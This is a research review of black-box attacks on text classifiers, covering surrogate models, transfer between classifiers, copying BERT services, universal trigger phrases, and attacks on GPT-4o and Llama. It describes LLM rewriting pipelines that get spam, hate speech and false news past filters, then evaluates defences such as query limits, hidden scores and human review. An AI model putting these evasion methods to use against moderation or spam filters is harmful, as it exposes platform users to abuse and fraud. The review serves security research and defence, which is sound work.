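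Attacks by direct query are harder when the text is long or the classifier returns only labels, without scores. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler succeeded about 93% of the time using BERT's scores and 827 queries per review, while PivotAttack succeeded 9.7% of the time using only labels and 100 queries. An average Yelp review has more than 100 words, so 100 queries are too few to test the deletion of each word once. PivotAttack also changed far fewer words than TextFooler, so the gap in success may not be due only to the missing scores and smaller number of queries.

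The number of queries these attacks need is the main reason to use a surrogate. At TextFooler's rate, the 1,000 daily calls of a free DatumBox account wouldn't be enough to attack one IMDB review. Shi and colleagues trained their best copy of DatumBox on 5,000 labels, about as many queries as TextFooler uses on four or five such reviews, and an attacker can reuse a copy for any number of texts. The attacker can also run the genetic search on the copy, which would take too many queries on the target, and can get scores from the copy even if the target returns only labels.

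### Do the altered texts still mean the same thing?

TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label switched from positive to negative. The new label is reasonable because the substitutions changed the review's meaning. If many successes are like this one, the success rates measure how easily an attacker can write a different review rather than how easily a classifier errs.

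Jin and colleagues had checked this with two human judges for each task. The judges gave altered and original film-review sentences the same label 92% of the time, and rated their similarity 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues objected to asking about similarity, because two sentences that differ in a couple of words are obviously similar even if one of those words reverses the meaning. When they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average answer for TextFooler was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure". The average for an attack that used the genetic search was 2.70.

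They then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity for words and sentences until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film-review sentences and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Under the stricter rules, the genetic search reached only 12.0%, even with an average of 4,432 queries.

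Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed crowd workers single replacements in context and counted a replacement as valid if the average rating was at least "somewhat agree". For TextFooler, about 24% passed. An attack is valid only if all its replacements are, so with $q$ for the share of valid replacements and $p(i)$ for the probability that an attack changes $i$ words,

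$$P(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,q^{\,i}.$$

At $q=0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. The average estimate across TextFooler's attacks was about 4%.

The formula assumes that each replacement in a text is valid or invalid independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues accept that this is false and think it makes their estimate too generous, because several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. But if some texts have many good synonyms and others have none, valid replacements will cluster in the same texts, and more attacks will contain only valid replacements than the formula predicts. Both critical studies also give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give 0.7, so some of the bad replacements may come from a looser setting.

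Hauser and colleagues also think that Morris and colleagues set their limits too high, because people accept some replacements that score below those limits. The original 86.6% is too high, but 10.6% is probably too low for an attacker who chooses good synonyms.

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), separates whether an altered text keeps its meaning from whether people still label it correctly, two questions that this dispute tends to treat as one. It showed 378 people reviews altered by nine attacks, and asked whether the meaning had survived and whether the review was positive or negative. TextFooler's texts averaged only 2.47 out of 4 for preserved meaning, but people still labelled 85.9% of them correctly, against 88.8% of unaltered reviews, a difference that was not statistically significant. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE,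 people labelled only 55.4% of the texts correctly, barely better than guessing.

TextFooler often changes what a review says without changing whether it is favourable. Most of those cases count as successful attacks if success is defined as an error by the classifier, but most don't if the text must also keep its meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both accept that the standard depends on the attacker. A spammer needs recipients to understand the offer and doesn't mind if "excellent" has become "terrific". Someone sending a phishing email also needs it to look normal, and the evidence on that is worse for the attacker. People in the 2023 study suspected a computer of altering 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals. That may overstate the problem, since the researchers deliberately included many heavily altered texts, and suspicion rose with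 the number of changes. At the other extreme, Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document, know that someone has tampered with it to get it past a filter, and don't care.

Other researchers responded by building attacks that choose replacements to fit the surrounding words. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but notes that some of its replacements aren't synonyms. A word can fit its context and still change the meaning, as when "the ending is wonderful" becomes "the ending is awful". BAE, which uses a language model to find words that fit, got the lowest ratings in Hauser and colleagues' study, 1.85 out of 7, even though it required a very high automatic similarity score for the whole sentence.

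The newest attacks still depend on such automatic scores. Belde and colleagues didn't ask people to check their altered texts, even though their attacks changed more than a quarter of the words in news items. Liang, Xiao and colleagues recruited ten students, but asked them whether PivotAttack had picked sensible words to attack, not whether the altered reviews kept their meaning.

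## How well do altered texts carry over to another text classifier?

An attacker can run a word-replacement search on a surrogate and send only the finished text to the target. Researchers have less evidence on how often attacks transfer between text classifiers than they have for images, which Gu and colleagues say dominate research on transfer.

Studies of text attacks report two percentages. The *transfer rate* is the percentage of the texts that fool the surrogate that also fool the target. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of the texts that the target classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a spammer starts with 100 emails that the target blocks, successfully alters 80 of them to fool the surrogate, and gets 40 of those past the target. The transfer rate is 50% (40 of 80), but the attack success rate is 40% (40 of 100).

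### Sixty-three classifiers against each other

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers and tested how well altered texts transferred between them. The texts were news items on four topics and sentences from film reviews. Most of the classifiers were LSTMs or convolutional networks with one to six layers, which read whole words, single characters or both. Three belonged to the BERT family, which splits words into pieces. The word-based models either learned their embeddings from scratch or took them from one of three public collections.

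The researchers used a greedy attack and a genetic attack, both of which could only replace words with dictionary synonyms. For each classifier, they took 500 altered texts that fooled it and tested them on the other classifiers.

The baseline is the transfer rate between two copies of the same classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below this baseline when the surrogate also differed from the target in one other property.

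| Property that differed | News, greedy | News, genetic | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of text (words, pieces, characters) | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps are much smaller for the genetic attack. A small gap could mean that texts altered by this attack transfer well to nearly every classifier or badly to nearly every classifier.

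The unit of text probably matters because it determines how a classifier handles a rare synonym. If "splendiferous" is not in its dictionary, a word-based classifier gets no information from it, while a character-based one can still use the opening letters it shares with "splendid". But part of this effect may come from pretraining, because every classifier that used both words and characters also used ELMo, a set of embeddings pretrained on a large amount of text.

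The next table shows transfer rates for the greedy attack on news items. GloVe is one of the public collections of word embeddings.

| Surrogate | Word-based target (GloVe) | Character-based target | ELMo target | BERT-family target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based (GloVe) | 50.3% | 21.9% | 33.6% | 17.4% |
| Character-based | 23.3% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 37.9% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
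| BERT family | 32.9% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Texts altered using surrogates outside the BERT family rarely fooled BERT models. Yuan and colleagues found that most classifiers relied on a few keywords, while BERT models relied on more of the text. For the headline "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", most classifiers relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", so replacing one of these words badly affected their predictions.

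Yuan and colleagues also conclude that texts altered to fool BERT models transfer slightly worse than others, but the figures don't really support this. Among surrogates of a different type from the target, BERT models did best against the character-based and ELMo targets, and their transfer rate never fell below about 33%. BERT is therefore a good first choice of surrogate for an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

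These rates may be higher than a real attacker would get. All 63 classifiers were trained on the same texts, which an outsider usually wouldn't have. The rates also count any altered text that the target gets wrong, even if it also gets the original wrong.

### Choosing a team of surrogates

An attacker who can't guess the target's design can attack several surrogates at once. To decide which ones, Yuan and colleagues scored each possible team $\mathcal{S}$ against a pool of targets $\mathcal{T}$:

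$$f(\mathcal{S})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\ \max_{s\in\mathcal{S},\,s\neq t}\ \min_{a}\ r(s,t,a)$$

$r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ under attack $a$. For each target, the formula takes the team member that transfers best to it, judged by the less successful of the two attacks. A near-duplicate of an existing member therefore hardly raises the score, but a member that transfers well to a different kind of target raises it more.

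There are about 68 million ways to choose six classifiers from 63, so the researchers used a genetic search. It merges two high-scoring sets, randomly keeps some of their classifiers and sometimes swaps one for a classifier from outside the merged set. The search usually chose better sets than a senior researcher did by hand, especially when the sets were small. Adding classifiers beyond six helped less and less. The six chosen for the greedy attack on news were three word-based networks, two ELMo networks and RoBERTa.

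In some cases, attacking a team of surrogates worked better than attacking a single surrogate that differed from the target only in its starting weights. The search may have missed the best teams, because it scores each team by its best member, while the attack averages the scores of all its members.

Yuan and colleagues then used the team of six to make a list of word-replacement rules. For each word in the training texts and each of its synonyms, they measured how far the swap moved the team's scores away from the correct label, and averaged this over all the texts containing the word. An attacker can apply the highest-ranked swaps to a new text without querying any model. They also made a simpler list from word counts by comparing how strongly a word and its synonym were associated with each label in the training data.

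| Texts and target | Rules from six surrogates | Rules from word counts | Greedy attack on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, average of 63 classifiers | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% (176 queries) |
| News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% (178 queries) |
| Reviews, average of 63 classifiers | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% (98 queries) |
| Reviews, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% (98 queries) |

On news, the rules worked as well as a search that queried the target more than 170 times per text. The success of the word counts suggests that so many texts transfer because classifiers learn the same links between words and labels from their training data. In the training reviews, "toilet" occurred only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, surely by coincidence. Every classifier trained on those reviews can learn this pattern, so replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" in a negative review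 shifts all of them towards a positive label. Lowd and Meek's 2005 list of good words used the same kind of information.

The rules also worked on classifiers that were not used to create them. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the rules fooled three such classifiers 68% to 74% of the time, compared with 68% to 76% for TextFooler, which used about 24 queries per text.

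However, the rules could change up to 30% of the words, and some swaps alter the meaning. One rule for positive reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre". A news item that fooled all 63 classifiers refers to "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush".

### Copying a BERT service

An attacker without the target's training data can train a surrogate on the target's outputs. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this on four BERT classifiers they had trained to stand in for commercial services. They sent each classifier texts from another source, such as Amazon reviews for a classifier of Yelp reviews, and trained a surrogate BERT model on the scores it returned. They then used the surrogate to find the most influential words in each text and added typos to those words.

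The table shows how often the target misclassified the altered texts. The first copy used as many queries as there were texts in the target's training data, and the second used five times as many. The costs are for the first copy at Google's prices at the time.

| Target | Queries and cost of the first copy | Typing errors: first copy, second copy | TextFooler: first copy, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
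| Blog posts | 7,098 ($7.10) | 64.9%, 76.5% | 34.7%, 64.4% |
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 ($22.10) | 48.6%, 47.3% | 27.5%, 27.1% |
| News | 112,000 ($112) | 47.5%, 53.6% | 18.5%, 24.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 ($520) | 35.5%, 43.3% | 17.3%, 21.9% |

He et al. got stronger results with typing errors than with TextFooler, and they present this as evidence that copying a target makes it more vulnerable. But TextFooler's results also depend on how many queries went into the copy, so it must have used the copy too. The comparison therefore shows that one way of using a copy works better than another, and the difference may also come from the kind of edit.

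The copy's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its altered texts would transfer. The news experiment used two sizes of BERT, base and large. When the target was base, the base and large copies were about equally accurate (90.5% and 90.7%), but the transfer rate was 47.5% with the base copy and 37.2% with the large one. When the target was large, the copy of the same size again did better, with a transfer rate of 59.3%, compared with 42.7% for the base copy.

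When the target returned only labels, without scores, the attack's success rates with typing errors fell by 8 to 15 percentage points, but it still fooled the blog classifier 51.4% of the time.

### One phrase for every review

All of these attacks alter each text separately. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) looked for a single phrase that would cause errors when placed at the front of any review. A text generator proposed phrases, and the researchers adjusted its input step by step to increase the errors of an LSTM sentiment classifier. They excluded words that express sentiment, because those could change the correct label.

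One phrase, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut the LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%. Another, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 83% to 9%. "Deeply affected" carries some sentiment in a film review, so the ban on sentiment words may not have excluded them all.

When the researchers added phrases made on the LSTM to reviews for a BERT classifier, its accuracy fell by 13.9 percentage points on positive reviews (from 92.9%) and 51.2 points on negative ones (from 91.2%). Phrases made on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.3 points on positive reviews and 25.3 points on negative ones. Phrases also transferred between LSTMs trained on two different review collections, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

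Because the attack adds the same phrase to every review, the results depend heavily on how well that phrase happens to work. This may be why the loss was so much larger for negative reviews than for positive ones. The phrases are also fairly conspicuous. People judged 44% of the texts from this attack to be natural, compared with 83% of ordinary texts.

### Ten versions of each text

In *SEP-Attack* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues return to teams of surrogates, but they don't try to find one best way to combine them. Their attack creates many versions of a text by giving the surrogates different weights, and sends the target up to ten. It measures each version by a *confidence margin*:

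$$\delta(x)=\sum_{n} w_n\Big(S_{n,y}(x)-\max_{y'\neq y}S_{n,y'}(x)\Big)$$

For each surrogate $n$, the expression in brackets is its score for the true label $y$ minus its highest score for any other label, and $w_n$ is its weight. The attacker wants the lowest possible total.

Suppose an attacker has two surrogates and wants to replace "wonderful" in a positive review. "Superb" gives a margin of 0.1 on the first surrogate and 0.5 on the second, while "terrific" gives 0.4 and 0.1. If the first surrogate has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, "superb" has the lower weighted total, 0.18 against 0.34. If the weights are reversed, "terrific" has the lower total, 0.16 against 0.42. The attacker doesn't know which surrogate is more like the target, so it makes sense to create both versions.

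The attack runs ten rounds of search with each of four sets of weights, which are chosen to differ as much as possible. In each round, it replaces more words than the limit allows, then restores the ones that matter least. To pick which versions to send, it replaces some of the changed words with close synonyms and checks whether the surrogates still tend to misclassify the text. A version that depends on one exact wording is less likely to transfer.

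The table gives success rates against BERT. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a success if at least one of the ten versions fooled the target. They compared the attack with six others that search by querying the target directly, up to 100 times per text.

| Texts | SEP-Attack | Yuan and colleagues' rules | Best of the six direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 70.2% | 38.0% | 63.1% |
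| News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 99.1% | 25.9% | 45.4% |

The surrogates were an LSTM, a convolutional network and two models closely related to BERT, so the attacker had guessed the target's design quite well. Success rates were between 63% and 99.5% when the target was an LSTM or a convolutional network.

The commercial services are a harder test, because their operators presumably trained them on other data. Liu and colleagues tried their attack with 100 Yelp reviews on sentiment classifiers run by Alibaba and Google. It fooled Alibaba's service on 59 of the 92 reviews that service had originally classified correctly (64.1%), and Google's on 73 of 97 (75.3%). The best direct attack fooled Alibaba's service on 55 reviews and Google's on 36. The difference on Google's service is large, but the four-review difference on Alibaba's could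 easily be chance.

We can't tell from these figures how often a single altered version of a review would succeed. If 75.3% of reviews had at least one successful version among ten, the average success rate per version could have been between 7.5% and 75.3%. If the versions succeeded independently, a 13% chance for each would be enough to produce the 75.3% figure. The researchers report that the attack also worked well with five versions per review.

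The final selection step and the diverse weights explain little of the improvement. Without the selection step, success against BERT on news fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, about two texts in 500. With random weights instead of diverse ones, it was 57.3%. On Yelp reviews, selection added 0.3 points if the full attack's success rate was 93.0%, as in the main results. The gain looks larger in the comparison with and without selection because the full attack's rate is listed there as 99.1%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the rest of the method, such as repeatedly replacing and restoring words.

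Liu and colleagues don't report asking people whether the altered texts kept their meaning. In one example, "great pho" becomes "whopping pho", which a reader could still take as praise. In an altered IMDB review, "good performances" become "adequate" ones and an "engaging" story becomes an "implicate" one. A success rate of 99% on long reviews is less impressive if the attack weakens or garbles the praise in many of them.

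### Language models with unpredictable labels

Liu and colleagues also attacked language models instructed to classify texts. Using the same four surrogates and again ten attempts, they made Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 misclassify 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of news items. These language models are very different from the surrogates, so the attack exploits weaknesses that are not confined to small classifiers.

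A language model may also answer with a label that wasn't on the list, such as "happy" when the options include "joy". Other classifiers give several labels to one text. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack for both cases:

1. Send the target 50 texts and record the labels it gives.
2. Sort the texts into three groups of similar texts and labels, for example one for mostly positive emotions.
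3. Train a surrogate to predict the group instead of the exact label.
4. For each text to be attacked, find the group least like it, and replace words with synonyms that push the surrogate towards that group.
5. Send the result to the target.

The table shows results for tweets that express one of six emotions and for film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive. The last column shows the results of the best earlier attack that searched on the target directly.

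| Target and texts | One attempt | Best of five attempts | Best direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, emotions | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% (17 queries) |
| GPT-4o, reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% (12 queries) |
| GPT-4.1, emotions | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% (15 queries) |
| GPT-4.1, reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% (16 queries) |

The highest success rate with one query per text was 50.81%, not counting the 50 queries used to train the surrogate. For classifiers that give several labels, Wang, Liang and colleagues measured the average share of the original labels that disappeared. If altering a tweet changes its labels from "joy", "surprise" and "love" to only "joy", the share is two-thirds. One attempt removed 29% to 53% of the labels on average.

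The surrogate may not have contributed much. It trained on 50 texts in batches of 32 for three passes, which is only six updates. Different ways of representing and grouping the texts made no consistent difference. Yet this model worked much better as a surrogate than Claude, a far more capable language model. The study had no control with random synonyms, so random changes might have worked nearly as well, as they did in some of Li's tests on network traffic.

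The labels are also easy to change. By the study's definition, an attack succeeds if the target gives the altered text a different label from the original. A change in GPT-4o's grade for a review from "very positive" to "positive" therefore counts as a success, although people might disagree about the grade too.

Another 2025 study, *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues), found that GPT-4o was much harder to fool with simple edits when the labels were clearer. The study used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. PromptAttack, an older attack that tells a language model to make fixed kinds of edits such as typing errors and synonyms, fooled the two models on at most 1.15% of texts.

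### Rewriting whole messages

Sultana and colleagues had more success by letting language models rewrite the text freely. In their main attack, one model explains why the target gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still similar. If the rewritten text fails, the process repeats, up to eight times. This costs about seven cents per text with GPT-4o.

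This is partly a direct attack, because the target's answer guides each new attempt. To test transfer, the researchers gave the successful texts to other, mostly smaller classifiers. The last column below multiplies the first two to give the share of starting texts whose altered versions fooled both GPT-4o and the second classifier.

| Texts | Fooled GPT-4o | Of those, also fooled a second classifier | Fooled both |
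|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 86.3% | 44% |
| Spam from a second collection | 47.4% | 99.3% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 68.5% | 51% |
| False news | 65.5% | 72.0% | 47% |

For spam, the second classifier caught only 90% of the unaltered messages, so some would have got through without being altered. The test also runs in the easy direction, since the texts had already fooled GPT-4o, which is probably harder to fool than the second classifier.

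The attack also worked between large models. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts and Llama-3-70B was the target, success rates ranged from 48% for one of the spam collections to 93% for hate speech. But the attacker could still see Llama's output after every attempt.

The high figures for hate speech may overstate how often the target made mistakes. Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewritten texts and found many less aggressive than the originals. If the rewriting removes the hateful content, "not hateful" is the right answer. The spam often lost its links and phone numbers. The researchers say a real spammer could put these back, but they didn't test whether the spam would still evade the classifier. Some of the false news had turned into openly fictional scenarios, but the similarity model still gave it high scores.

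### Newer models

The newest commercial model with results in any of these studies is GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Wang, Liang and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as targets but don't report results for them. *SEP-Attack* appeared in 2026, but the language models it used date from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

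A more recent model isn't always harder to fool. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 changed its label more often than the older GPT-4o on both kinds of text. Li's study of network traffic includes Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. On one dataset, records altered with three different surrogates fooled it 29% to 40% of the time. However, Qwen3-8B is a small model, and those records are mostly numbers.

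### An email filter in use

The Proofpoint email filter is still the best-documented case of a text classifier being copied outside a laboratory. The US government's vulnerability database entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), covers versions up to 8 September 2019. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), lists the severity as 3.7 out of 10.

Accounts differ on how far the attack went. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes the case as an exercise by researchers at the company Silent Break Security, and says their emails bypassed the live system undetected. NIST says only that the copy allows an attacker to write emails that get better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Proofpoint objected that the copied score did not directly determine whether an email was blocked. That would explain the difference, because an email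 could get a good score and still not reach the inbox. None of these records gives a success rate. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers presented the method themselves at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

### Do real attackers use surrogates?

The public cases provide little evidence that criminals use surrogate models. In the phishing case described by Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers' changes to images were too crude to require one. Their pages got past one part of the detector, a model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but according to PromptRiskDB, other parts still identified them as phishing. An attacker who copies only one component of a system may not learn how to get past the rest.

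Spammers may not need a surrogate, because they can send many versions of an email and see which ones get a response. Training a surrogate makes more sense when each attempt is expensive or when the target limits the number of queries.

But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that attackers don't use surrogates. If an attacker trains a surrogate on public data, the target's operator sees none of the preparation. Nothing in the finished spam email would show whether its author picked the words by hand, asked a language model to rewrite it or tested it on a surrogate.

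## What makes these attacks harder, and at what cost?

The operator of a classifier rarely sees the attacker's surrogate, so any defence has to be applied to the target. The operator can make the target harder to copy, decline to classify the inputs an attacker would pick, or make the target less sensitive to altered inputs. Most of these measures also have drawbacks for honest users.

### Limiting the number of queries

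A query limit, such as DatumBox's 1,000 free calls a day, slows an attacker down, and Shi and colleagues note that a service may also block users who call it too often. The delay depends on the target. In experiments by He and colleagues, copying a blog classifier took 7,098 queries, which would take about a week at 1,000 a day, but copying a Yelp classifier took 520,000, which would take 17 months. In the long run, the limit slows direct attacks more, because they need new queries for every text.

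Attackers can get around the limit by opening more accounts. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a study of defences against copying, cites Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign against its Claude models that involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, less than DatumBox allows in one day.

A strict limit also shuts out honest customers who have a lot of text to classify. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes an alternative that leaves the answers unchanged but requires the user's computer to do extra work for each one. Neither measure affects an attacker who trains a surrogate on public data and never queries the target.

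### Returning labels without scores

When He and colleagues' target classifiers returned only labels, without confidence scores, altered texts fooled them 8 to 15 percentage points less often. The surrogate models lost only 0.4 to 2.6 points of accuracy. The targets were as accurate as before, so the only drawback is that honest users lose the scores, which a customer may need to set a different threshold or have a person check doubtful cases.

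Hiding the scores may achieve even less if the target is very confident. Ullah and Khojasteh copied a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) with 50,000 queries. The copy was 81.4% accurate when it learned from scores and 81.6% from labels. Their target typically gave its first choice a probability above 99.999%, so the scores contained little more information than the label. Pal and colleagues found that scores helped a great deal on the same photographs, but they sent only 10,000 queries.

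### Returning altered scores

An operator can also change the scores it returns. He and colleagues tried adding random noise to them. A moderate amount made little difference to the target's accuracy, but the altered texts still fooled the target 25% to 52% of the time. A large amount cut this to between 17% and 33%, but the target's accuracy on blog posts fell from 97.1% to 62.2%, below the 81.8% of the copy trained on its noisy answers. Even the 17% to 33% may make the defence look more effective than it is. On three of the four datasets, the noisy target got more unaltered texts wrong than altered ones, so He and colleagues probably switched the noise off when they tested the altered texts.

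Ullah and Khojasteh choose the changes more carefully. The defender trains a small copy of the target and uses it to estimate, for each class, how much a higher score for that class would harm someone else's copy. If $p(x)$ is the list of true scores and $\Delta(x)$ the list of these estimates, the service returns

$$\hat p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p(x)+\lambda(x)\,\Delta(x)\big),$$

where softmax rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. The strength $\lambda(x)$ is different for every input. The defender sets it as high as possible, up to a fixed limit, without letting another class overtake the first choice. The label therefore never changes, and the target's accuracy stays exactly the same.

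On CIFAR-10, this defence cut the accuracy of a copy trained on the scores from 81.4% to 51.8%, and its agreement with the target from 83% to 52%. But an attacker who knows about the defence can ignore the scores and train on the labels, which gives a copy with 81.6% accuracy. Against such an attacker, the defence is no better than returning labels alone. The operator can still publish scores, but they are misleading, and some honest users may rely on them. *Caliber* (2026) points out that, with this whole family of defences, the same change in scores affects different model designs differently, so the operator has to tune its strength by hand for each model.

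### Giving wrong answers on purpose

Because the attacker relies on the target's labels, Shi and Sagduyu proposed in 2017 that the target deliberately change a few of them. Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi tested this idea on radio signals in *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (2018). A transmitter used a classifier to decide when a channel was free, and a jammer trained a neural network to predict successful transmissions so that it could block them. To spoil the jammer's training data, the transmitter sometimes did the opposite of what its classifier recommended. It did this when the classifier's score was far from the threshold, because the transmitter's behaviour was most predictable then.

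The last column of the table shows how much the defence reduces throughput when the jammer acts at random, so the defence has nothing to mislead. Throughput is the average number of packets that get through per time slot.

| Deliberately wrong decisions | Transmissions the learning jammer misses | Throughput against the learning jammer | Throughput against a random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 0.050 | 0.383 |
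| 10% | 17.5% | 0.132 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 33.9% | 0.194 | 0.268 |

When 20% of decisions were wrong, throughput against the learning jammer quadrupled, but it was still far below the 0.766 that the transmitter achieved with no jammer. A simpler jammer that only reacted to signal strength held throughput to 0.120 at the same error rate, so a jammer facing this defence would do better to use that method instead of learning.

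Changing the labels of a text classifier would be expensive for the same reason that it works. Suppose that a two-class target changes the labels of a share $p$ of its inputs, and that it was right about a share $a$ of those. Its accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,p-a\,p=-p\,(2a-1).$$

If the target changes its most confident labels, $a$ is close to 1 and nearly every change gives an honest user a wrong answer. Changing labels right at the threshold, where $a$ is about one half, barely lowers the target's accuracy, but the attacker's copy would learn only slightly different answers in a region where its predictions were already uncertain.

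Ullah and Khojasteh measured this trade-off by letting their defence change some labels. They argue that a defence which lowers the target's accuracy by one point for each point the copy loses is no better than deploying a worse model. Against an attacker who trained on the labels, the copy lost between 0.8 and 1.35 points for every point the target lost, and this ratio was higher when the defence changed fewer labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested copying attacks on targets that classify items in a network, such as linked scientific papers. It concluded that its attack was hard to defend against even when the target changed 10% of its labels at random. That change would reduce the accuracy of a target that was right 95% of the time to about 86%.

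Attackers can also recover the correct labels more easily when the changes are random, because the correct label is still the most common one among similar inputs. Ullah and Khojasteh changed labels systematically, and their copies learned the changes. That harms an attacker who wants an accurate classifier, but it may help one who wants to evade the target. A spam filter designed to pass some obvious spam makes new errors, and a spammer can use a faithful copy to find them.

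### Spotting unusual queries

An operator can also try to identify the attacker, which avoids degrading the answers for everyone. In *When Not to Classify*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) built a detector for Papernot and colleagues' copying attack, in which the attacker makes new images by shifting old ones towards the surrogate's decision boundary. Suppose the target labels such an image "3". The detector compares the network's internal values with those of typical threes and of other digits. If the values are unusual for a three but quite normal for an eight, the image is suspicious. One suspicious image is weak evidence of an attack, so the detector splits each batch of queries into groups of five and raises an alarm if any group looks suspicious enough.

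With large batches, the detector distinguished attack queries from ordinary test digits almost perfectly. A simpler version that averaged over the whole batch levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.95. However, the researchers tested only the fourth and later rounds of the attack. By the fourth round, images altered with the surrogate already fooled the target about 80% of the time, so the detector may catch the attack too late.

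AUROC also doesn't show how many honest users the detector would wrongly flag. Suppose one batch in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of batches from honest users. It would then flag about 55 batches from honest users for every attack it catches.

An attacker can avoid looking unusual by sending ordinary inputs. Shi and colleagues, for example, queried DatumBox with real tweets. *MISLEADER* (2025) argues that in such cases, telling hostile queries from honest ones becomes unreliable or impossible. Attackers can also break up the batches by spreading their queries over many accounts. The detector is more useful against crude attackers, such as those who send random noise or random words.

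### Sending doubtful inputs to a person

Even if an attacker succeeds in copying the target, the operator can make the copy less useful by having the target send inputs near its threshold to a person instead of classifying them. An attacker who picks those inputs then gains nothing.

In the earlier example with 10,000 texts, the target got 1,000 wrong, and 350 of those errors were among the 1,000 texts nearest its threshold. If people review those 1,000 texts, the target answers the other 9,000 and gets 650 of them wrong:

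$$\frac{1000-350}{10000-1000}=\frac{650}{9000}\approx 7.2\%.$$

For honest users, this is a modest improvement over 10%. Reviewers catch 350 errors in every 1,000 reviews, so they spend about two-thirds of their time confirming answers that were already right.

Review has a much bigger effect on the attacker, cutting the target's errors on the attacker's 1,000 picks from 225 to 33. Half the picks were near the target's threshold, and these now go to a person. The other half were no different from texts in general, so about 50 of those go to a person too. The target answers the remaining 450 and gets about 7.2% wrong, so the attacker would do just as well by picking from the answered texts at random.

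The attacker can still waste the reviewers' time, because those 1,000 picks create about 550 reviews, compared with 100 for 1,000 random texts. Unlike a label, a refusal also shows that the input is close to the boundary, which is what an attacker wants to know when training a copy.

Review works best when the operator has deliberately biased the target. For the spam filter with a threshold of 0.9, nearly 90% of reviews of messages scored just below the threshold would catch an error.

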